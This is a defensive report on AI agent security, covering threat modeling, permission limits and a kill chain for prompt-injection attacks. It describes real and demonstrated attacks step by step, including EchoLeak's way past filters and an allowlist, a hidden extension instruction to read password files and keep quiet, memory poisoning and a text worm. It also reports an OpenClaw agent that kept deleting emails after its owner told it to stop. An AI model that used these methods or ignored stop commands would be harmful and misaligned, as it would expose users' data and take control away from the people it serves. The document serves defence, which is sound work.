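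*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) argues that an external monitor allows only certain actions, whatever the model does. A guardrail relies on the model being unlikely to obey an attacker, an assumption that fails if the attacker persists. In the paper's experiments, adding guardrails to one set of controls cut the rate of attempted violations from 3.9% to 0.3% but left the worst case unchanged. Developers must also measure a guardrail's value again for each new model. If the accounts assistant's vendor replaces the model overnight, the firm's test results go out of date, but a rule that the assistant may open only 600 files still applies.

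### Errors without an attacker

The same limits can contain harm that no outsider caused. On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described losing control of OpenClaw, an autonomous agent she had connected to her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue said she had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a context that has grown too long, and the agent lost her instruction in the process.

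The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue's screenshots show it searching for everything older than February 15 that was not on its list of messages to keep. Within about three minutes, she asked it from her phone what it was doing, told it not to, and then twice told it to stop. It carried on, so she ran to the computer it was running on and killed its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that it had deleted hundreds of emails by then.

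The evidence is Yue's own posts and screenshots, and compaction is her diagnosis. She said she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but did not know whether she had missed one. PC Gamer noted that the word "stop" would apparently have halted the agent, and that Yue had tried only longer variations. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that speakers debated the case on the main stage of Mobile World Congress the following week.

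Yue's safeguard was an instruction in her agent's context, so it worked only as long as the instruction was there and the model followed it. The agent later told her that it had saved the rule to its memory, but that is also text and has much the same weakness. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete mail, or if the mail server had allowed only a few deletions an hour, losing the instruction would have done little harm. Yue had no reason to think that anyone had compromised her agent, but she would have set those limits if she had presumed that someone had.

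Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should assume an AI model is compromised, contain it from the start, and make sure an authorised person can always stop it partway through a task. He proposes treating models like powerful insiders, who "can make mistakes or be compromised" without being malicious. Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code, he writes, but they cannot trace a model's behaviour in the same way, and a vendor's assurances do not relieve the customer of responsibility. He also warns against relying on a second model to supervise the first, since that puts one opaque system in charge of another.

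The comparison with an employee has limits. Fear of dismissal or prosecution restrains a dishonest clerk, and a manager can question one, but neither works on a model. But Nadella's argument does not depend on why the model goes wrong, so it also covers misaligned action, in which the model pursues something its owner does not want even though nobody has attacked it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security agency published with international partners, takes a similar position. In a passage quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, it advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

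However, an attacker can do more damage than a confused agent within the same limit. If the accounts assistant may delete at most 20 files a day, a confused assistant will probably delete 20 unremarkable ones, while an attacker would pick the 20 that matter most to the firm. A limit chosen with attackers in mind will usually contain errors too, but one chosen only to contain errors may do little against an attacker.

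### The case against presuming it everywhere

Most attacks in Gray Swan's competition failed, and OpenAI says the same of the attempts it knows of against ChatGPT. Sophos, which recommends assuming breach, concedes that the best-known attacks are still research demonstrations and that no large company has yet suffered a widely understood catastrophe. But the threat is growing. Sophos cites a Google study of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. The study did not establish how many of these attempts harmed anyone.

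Training also makes models harder to fool, and may improve further. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person does, but says that using such a model will not always be feasible or affordable. Firms already let clerks open the shared drive and write to suppliers, even though clerks sometimes fall for phishing. If an agent became harder to deceive than those clerks, it would seem odd to give it much less access. One reply is that the agent may read every incoming message, and an attacker can test attacks on a private copy of it until one works, which is impossible with a clerk.

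Strict limits can also make an agent not worth having. Sophos reports seeing pilot projects fail because the agents were too constrained to be effective. Rose and colleagues made the same point about networks. An organisation could cut a resource off from the network and allow access only from a directly connected terminal, but in most cases that would stop people from working. They conclude that an organisation has to accept some risk to do its job. The NSA adds that staff may tire of denying access by default and always assuming a breach, and that most of the benefit disappears if they stop. For example, if an accounts agent needed a clerk's permission to open each invoice, the clerk would soon start approving every request.

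In practice, presuming that the agent is compromised means choosing permissions whose misuse the firm could survive, and the firm still has to judge how much loss it can bear. Taken literally, the presumption would rule out almost any agent, since no firm would knowingly give a job to someone under a criminal's control. The presumption also cannot prevent harm within the permissions the firm grants. If the agent's job includes recording suppliers' bank details, limiting its access to files will not stop it from recording false details. To prevent that, the firm depends on the model's judgement or on a person who checks the change.

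OpenAI takes a position between the two sides. It relies first on safety training and then limits what happens when training fails. If an attacker persuades the model to pass on private information, a separate check on outgoing requests is meant to block the transmission or ask the user about it. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it also uses software to cap refunds. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the same job would need.

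This is close to a presumption of compromise in its results, since it also accepts that some attacks will succeed. The two differ on whether a firm may widen an agent's permissions because its model resists attacks well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a robust model reduces the burden on other defences, but holds that security must not rest on robustness alone. The conflicting test results for Claude Code's Auto Mode support that caution. A firm can expect fewer incidents with a well-trained model, but that is a poor reason to let the assistant open 39,400 files it does not need.

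### Always, after outside text, or above a level of harm

A firm can apply the presumption at different strengths. At its strongest, it covers every step of every task. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, takes this view, telling operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This suits agents that run unattended, read mostly outside text, or could cause a loss that would ruin the owner. It clearly suits an agent that starts whenever a message arrives, because a stranger chooses when it runs and what it reads first. The drawback is that the agent is also restricted when it works on harmless internal material.

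A weaker version of this presumption applies only once the agent has read untrusted content. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) assumes that the model and the user are trustworthy at the start, but that an attacker may compromise the model while it processes data from its tools. David C similarly recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger has no right to open the firm's drive, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to open it either. A known supplier may ask about its own orders, so an agent reading that supplier's email could keep access to those orders and nothing else.

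This approach suits an agent whose internal work is easy to separate from its contact with outside material, such as one that spends most of its time on a company's internal ledger and occasionally looks something up on the web. It helps little with the accounts assistant, which opens outside mail in the first step of most tasks. The software must also track where text came from after the agent saves it, because an invoice on the drive is still a supplier's text and the assistant's saved notes may repeat a hostile email. The approach also doesn't cover accidental errors, since an agent can lose an instruction without having read anything from a stranger.

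Designers can also presume compromise only for actions above a set level of harm. OpenAI's stated goal, for example, is that potentially dangerous actions should not happen silently or without appropriate safeguards. Sophos similarly recommends approving safe and frequent actions automatically and asking a person about rare and irreversible ones. This approach suits a personal assistant that does a wide range of small jobs, has little access to other people's data, and has an owner who is present and attentive. The owner can let it sort newsletters freely but confirm every purchase themselves.

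However, someone has to rank the actions by harm in advance, and an action's harm depends on the circumstances. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, the seemingly trivial act of marking an email as read hid a critical contract deadline. An attacker can also combine steps that each fall below the threshold into a harmful result, as Rehberger did against Auto Mode.

The accounts assistant's basic permissions need to be set on the permanent presumption that it is compromised, because anyone can email it and it handles the firm's money. A harm threshold can then determine which remaining actions also need a clerk's approval, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

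### When the controls pay for themselves

Whether this is worth the money depends on how likely a compromise is and how much the limits reduce the loss. Suppose that a compromise costs the firm $400,000 if the assistant has wide permissions and $5,000 if it has narrow ones, and that the controls that keep them narrow cost $30,000 a year. These figures are invented. Let P be the chance of a compromise in a given year, and ignore the possibility of more than one. The average yearly cost is 400,000 × P with wide permissions and 30,000 + 5,000 × P with narrow ones. The two are equal when

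395,000 × P = 30,000

which gives P ≈ 7.6%. Above that chance, the controls pay for themselves on average.

| Yearly chance of compromise | Wide permissions | Narrow permissions and controls | Average effect of the controls |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | $20,000 | $30,250 | costs $10,250 |
| 7.6% | $30,400 | $30,380 | about even |
| 27% | $108,000 | $31,350 | saves $76,650 |
| 41% | $164,000 | $32,050 | saves $131,950 |

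The table's 5% and 41% are the yearly chances calculated earlier for 104 hostile messages, with success rates of 0.05% and 0.5% per message. The break-even point corresponds to a success rate of about 1 in 1,300. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, a tester would have to run about 3,900 independent attacks and see none succeed. Few firms will have such evidence, so the decision depends on a success rate that the accounts office does not know.

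The firm can still compare the two possible mistakes. If the true chance is 5%, buying the controls wastes $10,250 a year on average. If it is 41%, going without them wastes $131,950. If those were the only two possibilities, the firm should buy the controls unless it was at least 93% sure that the chance was 5%.

The result is more sensitive to the cost of the controls than to their occasional failure. If the controls failed completely in one compromise out of ten, the break-even chance would rise only from 7.6% to 8.4%. If the limits instead created $20,000 a year of extra work for the clerks, it would rise to 12.7%. The firm should count that work, since it is the usual complaint against strict limits. It should also count the honest errors that the limits prevent, which the calculation leaves out.

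The size of a single loss matters as well as the average. At a 5% yearly chance, the average loss is $20,000 a year, but the firm loses nothing in most years and $400,000 in a bad one. If it has $300,000 in reserve, a bad year closes the business, and the chance of at least one such year in ten is about 40%. Such a firm has good reason to pay for the controls even at 5%, just as people buy fire insurance that costs more than their average loss from fire. A large company that could absorb the loss might reasonably decline.

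The $400,000 also covers only the firm's own losses. If the stolen files contain employees' addresses or suppliers' bank details, other people bear part of the harm, and they had no say in the decision. If the possible loss would be intolerable even with narrow permissions, no amount of spending on controls justifies the risk, and David C's advice not to use a language model for the job applies.

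## Mapping the deployment and its attackers

Before the accounts office can narrow its assistant's permissions, it has to find out what the assistant can reach and who can influence it. Many firms have skipped this step. Leath and Huang (2026) write in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that every security team they talk to has developers already running agents in production without corresponding threat models.

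### Drawing the map

The map starts with a list of assets, the things the firm wants to protect. The accounts office's assets include its private files, the money it pays suppliers, an accurate supplier list, and an email address that suppliers trust. *Threat model*, an online guide to agent security, also lists audit evidence as an asset. If the assistant can write to the folder that holds its logs, an attacker could use the assistant to erase the record of an attack.

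The next step is to list everything the agent reads and who can write to it. Suppose the assistant also uses one extension, built by an outside developer, that turns scanned invoices into text.

| What the assistant reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Clerks' requests | Clerks |
| Shared inbox | Anyone with an email address |
| Shared drive | Employees, and outsiders whose attachments the assistant saves |
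| Its own notes | The assistant, after reading any of the other items |
| The extension's description and results | The extension's developer |

The list includes the description because the software puts it in the model's context to guide when the model uses the extension.

The firm then lists every tool, the credentials it uses and what those credentials permit. It should list tools by their effects, since a tool's name may not show everything it can do. The assistant has no tool called "change bank details", but the supplier list is a spreadsheet on the drive, so the tool that saves files can change any supplier's account number. The mail tool uses the shared inbox's account, which can email anyone. The drive tools use an account in the finance group, which is why they can open 40,000 files.

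The firm can draw the data flows by following one invoice. The mail tool copies a supplier's email into the context. The extension receives the attachment and returns text, which is added to the same context. The model then produces calls that save the file, update the supplier list, write a note and send a reply. Each of these steps is an arrow on the diagram. The model, its context, the notes and the software that runs the tools should each have a separate box.

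The next step is to mark the trust boundaries. In his conference talk *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?*, the security architect Christian Schneider sorts the parts of an agent system into five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents. Every data flow from one zone to another crosses a trust boundary. Memory needs a boundary because it carries text between sessions and sometimes between people. In Schneider's example, a summary from one user's session on Tuesday becomes context for another user on Friday.

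The accounts assistant works alone, but if the purchasing department's agent began sending it requests, the firm would need another boundary between the two. Schneider's rule is to trust another agent only as much as the worst input that agent accepts. Exchanges between agents can also cause harm without an attacker. Snyk Labs' *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates a system in which one agent queries a customer database and another posts to the chat service Slack. A user asked for a report on the top five customers to be shared with the team on Slack. The software selected a public channel before the first agent had fetched any data, and nothing checked the data when it passed to the second agent. Customers' names, email addresses and balances were posted in that channel, although each agent had stayed within its permissions.

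Finally, the firm writes down what it assumes is safe. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the OpenClaw agent's hardware, operating system, core software and model weights are safe, and it excludes social engineering that happens outside the agent's own channels. An accounts office should not copy that exclusion, because a fraudster who emails new bank details may also phone a clerk to confirm them.

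The accounts office makes five assumptions of its own:

- The mail server, the file store and the software that holds the tokens enforce permissions correctly.
- Backups can restore any file that the assistant overwrites.
- Clerks see the assistant's answers as plain text, so their screens never load an image from an outside address.
- Clerks pay suppliers only from the supplier list.
- Before each payment run, a clerk checks that every changed bank account matches an email from that supplier's address.

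### Four attackers

The firm can work out what different attackers are able to do, even though it will rarely know who they are. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft, classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. Deng and colleagues use three capability profiles: someone who controls content the agent reads, someone who tampers with its plugins, and an authorised user who tries to reach other users' data. The accounts office should split the first profile into suppliers and strangers, because a supplier's email gets more trust.

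A stranger who can only send mail controls the text and attachments of each message and can send as many as they like. They can't see the drive and don't know how the firm has set up its assistant, but they learn from any reply the assistant sends. If the firm uses a mass-market product, they can also test attacks on their own copy.

Someone who has taken over a supplier's mailbox can do all of this and is harder to detect. Their messages pass every check on the sender's identity because they come from the supplier's account. They can find invoice numbers, amounts and clerks' names in the old correspondence, and they can reply within an existing thread. They also receive whatever the assistant sends to that supplier.

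An employee who can write to the shared drive can plant a file there without passing a mail filter, and knows which folders the assistant uses. The employee may prefer to act through the assistant because it can open files the employee cannot, and the log will record any changes under its account. An outsider with an employee's stolen password can do the same things but usually knows less about the office.

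Someone who writes a malicious extension can use its description to attack the agent. In Schneider's hypothetical example, the attacker offers a tool that checks a program for outdated components and claims in its description that a compliance rule requires the agent to read files containing passwords, pass their contents to the tool and leave this step out of its reply. The attacker can also replace a harmless description with a malicious one a week after the firm approves it, which Schneider calls a rug pull. The extension may not need deceptive instructions, because its code could return false data, such as the wrong account number from an invoice.

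Add-ons written by honest developers can also let attackers in. Deng and colleagues cite a large audit of add-ons for AI agents that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of the community-contributed ones. These vulnerabilities are not evidence of malice, but an attacker who exploits one may gain much the same access as a malicious author.

Schneider suggests writing each attacker's goal as a first-person sentence, such as "As someone who controls a supplier's mailbox, I want the assistant to record a new account number, so that the next payment comes to me." This sentence contains a capability, an action and a loss, and the firm can look for all three on its map.

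### What the established methods add

STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is the oldest of the methods in common use. It has no numbered versions. The name stands for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst considers these threats for each component in the diagram. In the accounts office, the analyst would identify forged sender addresses, altered notes and a flood of mail that keeps the assistant from working. Repudiation would also be a problem, because the log may record that the assistant changed the supplier list but not whose text led it to do so.

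Schneider recommends keeping STRIDE for individual components, but it can miss attacks in which every component works properly. His example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that Aim Labs researchers demonstrated in 2025. An email with invisible instructions sat in the inbox until the user asked Copilot to summarize recent mail. Copilot then produced an image link whose address contained private text, and the user's browser sent that text out when it loaded the image. According to Schneider, email intake, retrieval, model access and tool permissions would each have passed a review.

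An agent is also hard to classify in STRIDE, where analysts usually decide which threats to consider by whether a component is a process, a data store, a data flow or an outside actor. Bishop Fox's *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE* points out that an agent can be all of these at once. Drawing the model, its context and its notes as separate boxes reduces the problem.

MAESTRO is a framework for identifying threats within and across the layers of an agent system. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. IriusRisk's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling* lists the original seven layers as foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, security and compliance, evaluation and monitoring, and the wider ecosystem of agents. Version 2.0 has ten layers in three domains, according to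 the Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership* page, and some of them, such as identity management and monitoring, cut across the rest.

The layers help an analyst remember parts that a diagram of tools leaves out. The accounts office might otherwise forget the monitoring service, which may store a copy of every invoice the assistant reads. But a 200-person firm that buys its assistant controls few of these layers and can only ask the vendor about the rest. The analyst still has to work out how a particular email could lead to a particular payment.

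OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, released *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) in December 2025. The list connects most of its ten risks to incidents, such as EchoLeak for goal hijacking. Seven of the risks apply directly to the accounts assistant: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chain vulnerabilities, memory poisoning, exploitation of human trust and rogue agents. The other three, unexpected code execution, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, matter less while the assistant works alone and cannot run code.

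The OWASP list provides common names for threats and helps a firm check for kinds of attack it has overlooked. It does not show where in a deployment to look, and Schneider says that without zones it is "a checklist with no map". Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, similarly objects that a designer can't tell from a threat's type which component is exposed or how long an attack takes to do its harm. Writers also interpret the names differently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use "rogue agents" for misaligned agents that conceal things and act on their own, while Schneider uses it for agents that nobody approved but everyone relies on.

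MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The US nonprofit MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's immediate aim and includes case studies and mitigations. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques in version 5.1.0, from November 2025, up from 66 a month earlier, and mentions version 5.4.0, from February 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. A threat model that relies on ATLAS should therefore record which release it uses.

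ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, which helps a small firm decide what to deal with first. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as having worked in a research or academic setting. One of the case studies is especially relevant to the accounts office. Zenity Labs, the research group that contributed it, describes a user asking Microsoft 365 Copilot for a vendor's bank details and getting fraudulent ones because of text an outsider injected. The outsider does not need access to any account at the firm.

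Since October 13, 2026, the general ATT&CK catalogue has also included AI-focused techniques, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists among the main additions in version 20. A firm whose security team already uses ATT&CK can start there. Neither catalogue shows whether the firm's own assistant is exposed, and a new attack may be missing from both.

For an office of this size, the most practical approach is probably to use STRIDE for the mail server, the file store and the other conventional parts, then check the result against the OWASP list. MAESTRO is more useful to a company that builds and hosts its own agents. With any of the four, the office still has to trace how content written by an outsider could affect what the agent does.

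### From source to sink

Source-and-sink analysis makes that connection. Programmers have long used it to trace untrusted input through code to the point where it could do harm. In Snyk Labs' other demonstration, a support agent had one tool for reading the logs of failed software builds and another for posting comments on a public page. An attacker proposed a code change and, in its description, asked for all passwords and keys in the log to be included in the comment, supposedly for debugging. The agent read the log and published four secrets. The source was the description, which anyone could write, and the sink was the public comment, so reviewing each tool separately would have missed the path between them.

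For the accounts assistant, the firm makes a table with sources as rows and sinks as columns, and considers whether text from each source could lead to each action. All the text enters one context, so any source could lead to any action unless ordinary software blocks it. The useful part of the exercise is therefore ranking the pairs.

The firm scores each source from 1 to 4 by how easily an attacker can write to it. A stranger's email scores 4 because sending one takes only an email address. A supplier's mailbox scores 3 because the attacker must take it over first. An employee's file scores 2, and so do the assistant's notes, which an attacker can reach only by first influencing the assistant. The extension scores 1 because the firm has to choose and install it. An attachment keeps the score of the email it came with, wherever the assistant saves it.

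Harm also runs from 1 to 4. A 1 is a nuisance, a 2 is damage that the firm will probably catch or can repair, a 3 is an error that may last for months, and a 4 is a loss the firm cannot undo. The scale follows UT Austin's advice to give the most scrutiny to external, irreversible actions, because a backup can restore a file but cannot make a disclosed file private again. Sending email therefore scores 4, saving a note 3, and overwriting files or answering a clerk 2.

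The harm from editing the supplier list depends on where the false account number comes from. If a stranger's email leads the assistant to change the number, the clerk's check before the payment run should catch it, because the supplier sent no matching email, so that pair scores 2 for harm. If the request comes from the supplier's own mailbox, it passes the check and the firm pays the attacker, so the score is 4. A false number from the extension scores 3, because the supplier did send an email and only a clerk who opens the scanned invoice would notice the difference.

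The table multiplies the two scores.

| Source (ease of writing to it) | Send email | Edit supplier list | Overwrite files | Save a note | Answer a clerk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stranger's email (4) | 16 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Supplier's mailbox (3) | 12 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Employee's file (2) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Assistant's notes (2) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Extension (1) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

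The products are useful only for sorting the pairs. A pair that scores 16 is not twice as dangerous as one that scores 8, and another analyst might score several pairs differently. Some scores also depend on the firm's assumptions. If clerks skip the check before the payment run, the score for a stranger changing the supplier list rises from 8 to 16. If an update lets the assistant's answers load images, an answer to a clerk can leak files, as in EchoLeak, and that pair's score also rises to 16.

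Four pairs score 12 or more. Two of them end in the assistant sending files out, so the firm can treat them as versions of one attack. That leaves three to carry forward:

1. A stranger's email makes the assistant send private files out of the firm.
2. An email from a supplier's hijacked mailbox makes the assistant record false bank details.
3. A stranger's email makes the assistant save a false note that affects later sessions.

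The firm should still consider the second version of the file theft, in which the attacker uses a supplier's mailbox. A rule that let the assistant write only to known suppliers would stop the stranger, but the assistant could still send files to that mailbox.

The false note scores lower for harm than the other two, but there is less evidence about how well agents resist such attacks. Chu's survey of 116 papers found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions. It does cite MINJA, an attack that used ordinary queries to plant false entries in agents' memories with a 98.2% success rate. That rate measures only how often the attack planted an entry, and the harm depends on what the agent later does with it.

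### How maps go wrong

A common mistake is to draw the whole assistant as one trusted box, which hides the boundary inside the context. The diagram then shows mail entering an approved component and approved requests leaving it. Schneider criticizes diagrams that omit the boundaries between zones. On the accounts office's map, an arrow should run from the stranger's email into the context and through the model to the mail tool, and the text should be treated as untrusted the whole way.

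Another mistake is to treat internal files as safe. If one in five of the 300 outside messages a day has an attachment that the assistant saves, the drive gains 60 outsiders' files a day, or 15,000 in a working year. They would make up about 27% of the drive, even though every file is behind the firm's own login. An attacker may need to plant only a few files. Schneider cites PoisonedRAG, a study in which five planted documents among millions produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time when the system used a basic form of search by meaning. More elaborate search reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. The file store should therefore record where each file came from, because a file's folder does not show who wrote it.

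Inherited permissions are easy to overlook because they can change without anyone reconfiguring the assistant. If a director gives the finance group access to a folder about a planned merger, an assistant whose account belongs to that group can read the folder immediately. The firm can catch this by having the file store list everything the account can open, instead of relying on the settings chosen at installation. Extensions can inherit access too. Schneider notes that a tool running on a developer's computer may pick up access tokens that other programs left in its environment.

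A map also goes out of date when the firm adds a tool. Suppose the accounts office gives its assistant a tool that looks up suppliers on the web. Web pages become a new source, and the tool is also a new sink because a requested web address can carry stolen text. The table grows from 25 pairs to 36. One of the 11 new pairs, from a stranger's email to a web request, would score 16, as high as any pair on the old map. An attacker could also use it to get around any limit the firm had placed on outgoing mail.

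The firm should redraw the affected part of the map before it turns on a new tool, widens an account's access or connects another agent. An extension can change without the firm deciding to change it, so the firm should keep a copy of the description it approved and review the map again if the current description differs.

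## Tracing an attack stage by stage with a kill chain

The accounts office's map pairs the places where an attack can start with the actions that could do harm, but it leaves out the steps between them. A kill chain adds those steps by describing an attack as a sequence of stages, so that a defender can look for a way to notice or stop it at each one.

### The 2011 model

The term comes from the US military, whose targeting doctrine has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, adapted it to computer intrusions. They worked at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin and were concerned with well-funded groups that attack the same organisations repeatedly over several years. Their chain has seven phases:

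1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches the target, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the attacker hides a malicious program in a file such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, often as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the program starts to run, either through a software flaw or because it tricks a user.
5. Installation: the program sets up a backdoor that lets the attacker return.
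6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts the attacker's server and takes orders from it.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, usually stealing data.

The attacker has to get through every phase, so, as Hutchins and colleagues put it, "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". If an intruder comes back with a new exploit but uses the same control server, a firewall rule blocking that server still stops the intrusion.

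They also advise defenders to work backwards. A company that catches a machine contacting an attacker's server knows the first five phases have succeeded. If it only cleans the machine, it will not learn how the file got in, and the same delivery method may work again.

### Seven stages for agents

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi propose a different chain for attacks that work through a language model. They call the text that carries such an attack promptware, by analogy with malware.

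In Brodt and colleagues' kill chain, the first stage, initial access, is the prompt injection itself, which ends once the attacker's text is in the model's context. In the second stage, privilege escalation, the text gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse, which they equate with jailbreaking. "Privilege" here means the model's willingness to use abilities it already has, so no account gains new permissions.

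Reconnaissance comes third, after the attacker has gained access, whereas in the 2011 model a person researches the victim beforehand. Here the injected text has the agent look for files, connected tools and places to store things, then choose the next step based on what it finds. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know in advance which product will read the text, which is useful when the instructions are on a public web page that many different agents may visit. An attacker who already knows the target can skip this stage.

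Persistence lets an attack continue after the first run. In the weaker form, the hostile text sits in stored mail, a document or a calendar entry and has no effect until a user's request triggers a search that brings it back into the context. In the stronger form, the text gets into the agent's long-term memory, which the software loads into every session. The accounts assistant's notes allow the stronger form, and deleting the hostile email does not remove the text from them.

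Command and control lets the attacker change the instructions later. Brodt and colleagues say it requires both persistence and an agent that fetches text from the internet. The accounts assistant has no web tool, but its inbox could serve the same purpose, because the attacker can email new instructions at any time.

In lateral movement, the attack spreads to other applications, devices or people. In one demonstration, researchers put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. Google Assistant read them when the user asked about upcoming meetings, but did not act until the user said something like "thanks". It then opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. In other cases, the injected text spreads through shared files or messages to other people's agents, so a single injection can compromise many systems.

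In the last stage, actions on objective, the attacker does the intended harm, such as stealing data, sending fraudulent messages in the owner's name or transferring money. The application's permissions limit the damage. If the agent can run code, the attacker may install ordinary malware and begin a second, conventional kill chain.

### Thirty-six incidents and studies

Brodt and colleagues applied this model to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The totals below come from counting the entries in their table.

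| Stage | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---:|
| Initial access | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 1 |
| Persistence | 17 |
| Command and control through prompts alone | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 36 |

In the same table, 13 cases covered four stages, nine covered five, and none covered more. That adds up to 22 cases with four or more stages, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as "at least twenty-one".

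Both cases of command and control through prompts alone involved well-known assistants. In October 2024, Johann Rehberger planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep fetching new commands from a public GitHub page. In January 2026, an attack called Reprompt made Microsoft's Copilot repeatedly fetch its next instructions from the attacker's server. In several other cases, the attacker gained remote control by getting the agent to install conventional malware.

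Attacks have come to involve more stages over time. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since. However, Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, and many are demonstrations by researchers, who have reason to make each one more elaborate than the last, so the trend is better evidence of what attackers can do than of what they usually do.

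An attack with few stages can do more harm than one with many. In November 2024, someone posed as an administrator and got Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000. That attack had three stages, while the Morris II worm had five and was only run in a laboratory.

### EchoLeak

Brodt and colleagues count four stages in EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs found in January 2025. Copilot could read an employee's mail and files but could not send email, so an attacker needed another way to get data out. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how the researchers got past a different safeguard at each step.

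The attack began with an email to the employee that read like an ordinary request to its human recipient. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions let it through, which gave the attacker initial access. The email then stayed in the mailbox, which counts as the weaker form of persistence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, Copilot retrieved it and put it in the same context as the company's own documents. Brodt and colleagues count this automatic mixing as privilege escalation.

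The email contained instructions for Copilot to put the most sensitive details in its context into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links, but its filter missed one link format. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as an image, which a browser loads automatically. Because the browser was set to refuse images from unapproved sites, the researchers routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which fetched the attacker's address and delivered the data. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

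People call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything, but it still depended on the employee asking Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. If an agent started whenever mail arrived, the attack would work without the employee asking anything.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it on June 11. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

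EchoLeak shows the limits of the rule that one mitigation is enough. Any one of the product's three relevant safeguards would have stopped the zero-click version of the attack if it had worked, but the researchers could test each one for gaps. Two of the safeguards, a link filter and a list of approved sites, were ordinary software, where engineers can permanently fix a particular gap. The third was the classifier, which new wording might evade again.

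### The Morris II email worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) introduces a worm made of text, called Morris II after a 1988 internet worm. It targets email assistants that search old messages for background when drafting new ones.

The attacker sends the user one email, and the user's software stores it with the rest of their mail. Later, the user asks the assistant to draft a message, and a search for related mail brings the hostile email into the model's context. The email uses role-play to get the model to cooperate, which is the privilege escalation stage. The model then copies the hostile text, which is a worm, into the draft, along with private details from other emails. Once the user sends the message, the worm is also in the new recipient's mailbox. The attack has no reconnaissance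 or command-and-control stage.

The private details do not go back to the attacker, because the email software chooses the recipient and the injected text affects only what the message says. The worm can embarrass victims by exposing their data to colleagues and contacts, but it is of little use to a data thief. The accounts assistant would be more vulnerable to data theft, because its model also chooses the recipient.

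Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on an assistant they built, using 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the assistant drew on 20 old emails at a time, the worm spread in about one in five of the replies and expanded drafts the assistant produced. The worm spread less often when the assistant wrote new messages from a subject line alone, because the assistant's search of old emails was then less likely to find the worm.

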